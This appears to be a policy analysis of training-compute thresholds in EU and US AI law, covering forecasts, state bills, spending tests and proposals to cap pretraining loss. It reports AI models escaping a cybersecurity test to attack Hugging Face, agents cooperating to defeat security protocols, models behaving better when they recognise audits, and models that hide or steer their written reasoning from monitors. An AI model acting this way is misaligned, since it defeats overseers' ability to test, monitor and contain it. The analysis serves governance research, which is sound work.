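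| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above 10^26 operations is close to the number above 10^25 two years earlier. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore give the Commission about two years before it faced the same number of models again. Even at 10^26, the median estimate for the end of 2026 is more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on.

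The forecast has held up so far, but it has hardly been tested. Epoch's 33 models in mid-2025 had already reached the bottom of the interval for the end of that year, and the count would have passed the median if all 22 doubtful models belonged on the list. However, Kumar and Manning already knew of about 30 such models when they published in April 2025. On Epoch's list, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, against a forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of the year. The list stops before 2026, so it doesn't show whether the totals have kept rising as fast as predicted.

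Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the check provides less support than a test on new data would. Epoch AI made a separate forecast, starting from investment in the largest training run. It expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they share its omissions.

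The number of models the Act covers differs from all of these totals. Some Chinese models are not for sale in Europe, and a video generator may not count as general-purpose, but companies that heavily modify models could add to the number. Almost all of the 33 models on Epoch's list came out before August 2025, so their providers have until 2027 to comply.

### A line that follows the largest run

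A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months, and the rules cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is about 15 new models a year, with no upward trend, while the fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The yearly number would still vary; from 2020 to 2023, the relative rule would have covered 7, 19, 16 and 11 models.

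A single very large run can also move a relative threshold abruptly. Epoch estimates that the largest known run before February 2025, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, used 5 × 10^25 operations, which puts the relative threshold at 5 × 10^24, half the European one. Then xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold ninefold at the next update. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list reach the new level. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall growth of the largest runs instead, to smooth out such jumps. Either way, the regulator needs to know how much compute the leading companies use, and they rarely publish it.

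The larger drawback is that dangerous capabilities fall below a relative threshold sooner than a fixed one. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold does too. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold, a capability exactly at the threshold one year would need only a fifteenth of the new threshold the next year, compared with a third of a fixed one. Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim is to learn early what the newest models can do or to cover every model with a particular level of capability. A relative threshold suits the first aim, but the second requires lowering the threshold as methods improve.

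## The American line at 10^26 operations, and the move to lower it

American lawmakers have mostly set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The number comes from an executive order that President Trump has revoked, but California, New York and Illinois have since written it into law. AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower that state's threshold to 10^25.

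| Measure | Compute threshold | Financial test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Export rule on model weights (2025) | 10^26 | None | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| SB 53, California (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force |
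| RAISE Act, New York (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | 10^26 | Same as California | Signed in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House (2026) | 10^26 | Duties increase with the developer's size | Sent to committee in July 2026 |
| AB 1, California (2026) | 10^25 | R&D spending above $100 million for the strongest duties | Introduced |

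### A number from an executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the federal government about the training run, the company's measures to protect the model's parameters from theft, and the results of its safety tests, but the order gave officials no power to stop a run.

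No model on the market in October 2023 had used 10^26 operations. The threshold was about five times the compute of GPT-4, a leading model of the time, or roughly one year's growth in the largest runs. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the number. It was a guess about where the next generation of models would begin.

The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. These models are much smaller than chatbots but might help someone design a dangerous virus. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. The state laws that followed have no separate threshold for biological models and cover only models with a broad range of uses.

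The order also required owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second to report each cluster's location and computing power. It didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers or about 50,000 using 8-bit ones.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok-3, the first model known to have passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI may have had to report Grok-3 while training it, when the order was still in force.

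California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, attached much heavier duties to the same number. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). If a developer broke these rules and such harm followed, the attorney general could have sued for damages. The bill also used the order's cluster threshold. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cluster operators would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down machines a customer was using to train an advanced model.

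Critics objected that falling prices would bring ordinary models above 10^26 operations. Wiener added a second condition to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, requiring that training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the cost test would have doubled the real threshold in that time without a vote. The test protects small developers, but it raises the threshold while better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability.

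Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to any compute threshold, yet a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. The later law requires much less of developers, which fits Heim and Koessler's view that a crude measure should trigger only light duties.

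In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration also used 10^26 operations as a threshold in an export rule. A company would have needed a licence to send the parameters of a model trained above that threshold to most countries, unless the parameters were already public. It would not have needed a licence to train the model. The rule exempted models weaker than the best openly published one, so its reach would have narrowed as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

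### The three state laws

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model learns from broad data and can serve many purposes. The count covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, so it includes the recent growth in these later stages of training.

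Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, and must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly inform the state about risks from models they use internally.

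The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

SB 53 is meant largely to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. This approach depends on companies reporting what goes wrong, but SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether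 OpenAI had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both tests with California's definitions, removing the only provision in these state laws aimed directly at distillation.

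The duties now largely match California's, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the act also exempts universities engaged in research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The territorial limit probably matters little for a popular chatbot, since New Yorkers use it too.

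Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds outside checks on AI developers. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes new duties for large developers to report risks. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the law uses California's definition of a frontier model and adds a yearly independent audit of safety practices. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which the public can't judge from the document alone.

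### Why the laws also look at revenue

The compute used for one model is a poor indicator of whether its developer can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team. As chip prices fall, smaller companies can also afford large runs. If the trend continues, in a little over four years a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $18 million, which many start-ups could raise. Under a revenue test, they would face only the lighter duties.

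If a rich company found a way to train a model with 10^26 operations for $50 million, SB 1047's cost test would exempt the model, but the company would still have the full duties under SB 53's revenue test. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid those duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

But revenue is a poor measure of how advanced a developer's research is. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. A company like this could use well over 10^26 operations to train a model without taking on the extra duties of a large developer. A supermarket chain that trained one such model would count as a large developer because of its grocery sales.

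The test also uses the previous year's revenue. A company that earns $400 million one year and $4 billion the next has only the lighter duties throughout the second year, even if it releases one of the most capable models in the world that year. A test based on research spending avoids most of these problems, and it is central to a broader argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models.

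### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House and now works at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made that argument in 2025. They would apply the law to any company that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research. Their sample text sets the amount at $1 billion, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. They leave open what the company would then have to do, which could range from only disclosing information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

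Their main evidence against compute thresholds is o1, a model that OpenAI first released in September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it did better on many problems when it had more time to reason, a gain that training compute doesn't measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

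Counting also gets harder as training methods change. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed experiments, synthetic data and the learning a model does after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold that invents a better design, which the company uses to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the rules for the first model also apply to the second. Different states could give different answers, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the line.

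The European guidelines show that a regulator can settle many of these questions. The Commission's answers are somewhat arbitrary, but companies can follow them. The harder problem is that a precise count may still be a poor guide to what a model can do.

A law could instead apply directly to models with dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the company under the law. It would also require regulators to know in advance which capabilities are dangerous, although finding that out is one of the main purposes of early regulation.

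Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a training method that a foreign government wants to steal, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, or combine a powerful model that lacks biological knowledge with a weaker one that has it. A law that covers the company can address all of these dangers. Regulators also don't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report regularly on everything it is training and using.

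Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because a bank's failure can make a previously safe account risky overnight. Regulators can approve medicines separately, since a medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next. A chatbot that its developer constantly updates and runs on its own servers is more like the bank account. The comparison fits less well once a company publishes a model's parameters, because other people can then run and change the model whatever happens to the company.

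A spending test has measurement problems too. Accountants would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as AI research and how to treat chips that a company buys in one year and uses for five. The sample text also counts only spending on research into models intended to have broad abilities comparable to a person's, a much vaguer criterion than a number of operations. In the test's favour, courts and tax authorities have long experience with disputes about company accounts, while almost nobody has litigated a FLOP count.

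Companies might try to avoid regulation by splitting their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American courts already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to spot. This is persuasive for American companies, whose records courts can demand, but less so for foreign ones.

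The Chinese company DeepSeek is a difficult case for both compute and spending tests. Its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far below both the American and European thresholds. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 on many benchmarks. A $1 billion spending test might have covered the company, but DeepSeek doesn't publish its research budget, and an American regulator would have had trouble obtaining it.

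Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. They are probably right if the aim is to cover those companies, but wrong if it is to cover everyone who can build a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and chip prices keep falling, the cost of training an equally capable model falls about fourfold a year. If research costs fall as fast, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today, the amount that triggers the law, would cost a follower less than $100 million in about 20 months.

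They acknowledge this weakness, writing that for serious risks from models behind the frontier "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest making vital infrastructure more resistant to attack, but they see strict controls on who may possess powerful models as a threat to personal liberty. They still think the leading companies would need special rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first.

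They also accept combined tests as a reasonable intermediate step. SB 53 is one, but it uses its compute threshold both to help identify large frontier developers and to determine which of their models need a published report. If OpenAI releases a strong model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the law treats OpenAI as a large frontier developer but doesn't treat the model as a frontier model. Lowering the compute threshold would close part of this gap, while a spending test for companies wouldn't close it unless the duties also applied to their smaller models.

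### The dispute over 10^25

The main federal proposals keep the higher threshold. A bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act matches California's definition, according to Maldonado. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of the same effort, also applies from 10^26 operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026.

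*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The department could change the compute threshold by rule, without waiting for Congress. In California, SB 53 only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

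Anthropic has sought a federal law too. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for federal legislation.

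David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, responded on 30 November by attacking a proposed threshold of 10^25. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models and would cover start-ups and independent developers. Compliance costs would hurt these developers more than large companies, which could gain an advantage. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it gives the government little information before harm occurs.

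Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 a week after Sacks's remarks. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it as a tougher SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25 operations. The bill would also treat AI systems that improve themselves as a catastrophic risk.

According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess a frontier model before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of an incident would include the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. The state would place evaluators inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

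The bill defines large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, a tenth of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion figure. This would cover a well-funded company with no sales, which SB 53 does not cover. SB 27, a companion bill that would cap research compute, uses the $1 billion figure along with a threshold of 10^25 operations for a model.

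Supporters of the lower line can answer Sacks by pointing to this spending test. Mowshowitz argues that the bill's meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, and that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage rather than protect them from competition. This is a good answer on the embedded evaluators. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so a start-up could train such a model while spending far less than $100 million.

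It doesn't fully answer Sacks, because some duties apply to every frontier developer. A start-up that passes 10^25 would need staff who could recognise an incident and report it within a day, and it would have to assess its model for catastrophic risk if that duty isn't limited to large companies. This could be a noticeable expense for a company with 20 employees. Bauer-Kahan could reduce it by limiting more of the duties to large developers while keeping the lower threshold for their models.

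Start-ups that only adapt other companies' models are a separate case. Llama 3.1 405B is above the lower line, so if the original training counted, any modified version would be too. SB 53 avoids this by covering only developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If AB 1 keeps that wording, a company that fine-tunes the model with a small amount of compute would not become a frontier developer.

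The hundredfold gap that Sacks mentions is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. About 14 months passed between the signing of SB 53 and the introduction of AB 1. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it fell about fifteenfold in that time, and lowering the threshold tenfold would not fully restore the law's original reach. If it fell threefold a year, it fell less than fourfold in that time, and the new threshold would cover weaker models than SB 53 did when Newsom signed it. Anthropic's disclosure that strong models came from runs below 10^26 strengthens the case for lowering the threshold.

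The lower threshold would cover many more models but perhaps not many more companies. Kumar and Manning forecast that at the end of 2026, about three times as many models will be above 10^25 operations as above 10^26. Large companies make several models each, so many of the additional models may be smaller ones from developers that SB 53 already covers. Regulators would have to read more reports, but those reports could cover some of the strongest models in use.

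AB 1 has considerable political support. Mowshowitz reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it. Those employees don't speak for their companies. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign it. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that both Newsom and Becerra support new rules.

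Passing the bill will still take time. California's constitution normally prevents committees from acting on a bill in its first 30 days. New laws usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from 2028. Legislators could bring it into force sooner with a two-thirds vote.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If a later version kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and overrode state law, models between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose the coverage that AB 1 is meant to give them.

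## Anthropic's disclosure that strong models were trained below the American line

On 4 December 2026, three days before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. Such models don't count as frontier models under the American state laws.

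Laboratories usually keep these figures secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, McCandlish accepted that publishing the figures would help Anthropic's competitors but thought the issue had become too important to stay quiet about. He wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, though he can't see their figures.

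### Which models are below the line

McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model, and "most" allows exceptions, which may include Anthropic's strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from hardware and prices, argues in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement is consistent with the top Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations in training. He thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the line.

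Even on that reading, outsiders had guessed too high. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations and now estimates about a quarter of that. Epoch AI's 2025 list included Claude Opus 4 as one of two models above 10^26, though Epoch called the estimate speculative. McCandlish's statement doesn't cover that model, which came out in 2025, but it gives a reason to doubt both Epoch's estimate and forecasts of how many models will be above the American line, such as Kumar and Manning's median of 24 by the end of 2026.

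McCandlish confirmed on X that the low totals include reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pre-training, as backslashN notes. SB 53 also counts these stages. A European count could be higher, because the Commission also includes the compute a company uses to generate private training data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 line had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and carried out an attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

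SB 53 may not have covered the attack because its rules on loss of control apply to frontier models, and the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If this was the reason, as McCandlish's remark implies, OpenAI also had a dangerous model below the line. But the law also covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, which an attack on a company's computers would rarely do. If that was the reason, a lower compute threshold would not have made OpenAI report the attack. California would have needed a broader definition of an incident, which AB 1 also contains.

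State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. But that bill used the same 10^26 line, so if the attack fell outside SB 53 because of compute, it would have fallen outside SB 1047 too.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom issued in September 2026, cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. The state will soon have a chance to reconsider the compute line, because by 1 January 2027 its Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

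### Why compute and capability come apart

On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article explaining how fairly small runs can produce strong models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, reports his view that better methods have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. He expects this to continue as AI makes researchers more productive. If so, a developer that put no limits on its internal research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run.

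That would be a serious problem for SB 53, which applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A new company could build some of the world's best models and have no duties under the law, however large its revenue. Published estimates are that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year, so Kaplan's forecast is plausible even if the decline never speeds up further.

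The growing use of reinforcement learning is another reason. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most laws assumed developers would keep improving models by pretraining larger ones, just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

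Lawmakers can count these operations, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some training techniques add more capability per operation than others. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in ability if their developers divided the compute differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. This roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the timing alone doesn't prove they caused it.

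Distillation, longer reasoning and tools added after training further weaken the link between a model's training compute and its capability. With distillation, the student's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the European threshold nor the revoked American one counts compute used to run a model.

### What pretraining loss measures

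A regulator could instead look at how well a model has learned. During pretraining, a model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average, over all tokens, of

−ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At nine tenths, the loss would be 0.11. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Better prediction also allows better compression, since a computer needs less space to store a text that a model can mostly predict.

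On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training better predictors, and that loss is therefore the natural way to track AI's progress. OpenAI measured all the models on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of their training.

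GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 on this text, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.5, 2.1 and 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

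Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. This fits Caputo's warning, but pretraining then became a major source of progress again. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

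Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's losses, also measured on the company's own code. According to 机器之心, they fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and an internal model reached 0.225 in November. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April and 0.043 a year since, so its decline also sped up in 2026, but only to about twice the earlier rate.

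Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict code better than OpenAI's. The companies use different test texts. Anthropic also splits words into more tokens, as Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) explains. If a model has a loss of 1.2 on a word that counts as one token, splitting the word into two tokens lowers the loss per token to 0.6, provided the whole word is equally hard to predict. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

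### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The developers would then set the next limit and another milestone.

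Better methods don't weaken a loss limit the way they weaken a compute threshold. If a new technique lets a developer reach a given loss with a tenth of the operations, the limit still applies at the same level of predictive ability, whether a person or an AI system invented the technique. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may start to learn dangerous behaviour.

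Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but says he doesn't know what they will be. At the rate Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after its November model, and 0.68 after about four months. Companies that wanted to stop before this range would have to agree on a limit by about February 2027. According to Davidmanheim, several OpenAI employees responded to criticism by saying that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for different tokens would be easy.

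In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, list four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. They think two of them matter little. A trusted outside body could write a shared test for all companies, and although a loss figure doesn't show which dangers a model poses, they think there are already enough reasons to slow down.

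His third problem is that nobody knows how low loss can go, since part of any text is unpredictable. Larsen and colleagues see this problem, too, as a question of when to apply a limit, and they want one now.

They take the fourth problem more seriously, which is that a loss limit does not restrict reinforcement learning. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for developers to create a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then help build stronger ones despite the limit.

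Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies at the limit would keep finding better training methods, and could apply them all at once if the limit rose or if one company broke the agreement. They also worry that someone could steal the methods, so they would restrict research into pretraining methods as well.

Even so, they support the proposal. They argue that the time gained by a delay can be worth more than the time lost to faster progress afterwards, and that companies could add to a first agreement later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, is less convinced. He would rather limit the compute companies use for AI research, because restricting only the finished models lets research continue.

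### Kaplan's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

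| Model | Loss on its developer's own code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model. Scores are not perfectly comparable between companies because, as 机器之心 notes, Anthropic tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, but this doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3. Over longer periods, capability does rise as loss falls, and each company's lowest-loss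 models have its highest scores.

The second drawback is that a company can easily make its loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so small changes to how a company trains or tests a model could raise the loss without making the finished product less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice this immediately, but subtler changes might have honest explanations. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

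The third drawback Kaplan sees is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards. If one rewards bad behaviour, intensive training strengthens that behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence of flawed environments contributing to some recent incidents.

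As further evidence, he gives results from automated audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. The models with larger and stronger pretraining misbehaved less:

| Model | Misbehaviour score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak support for his argument. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise a test, as Kaplan acknowledges, so it may have behaved better while being audited. The comparison also doesn't cover the case he fears, in which a company gives a weaker pretrained model much more reinforcement learning.

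OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 can also control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Neither company has shown which risk is greater, and the case for limiting only one kind of training depends on the answer.

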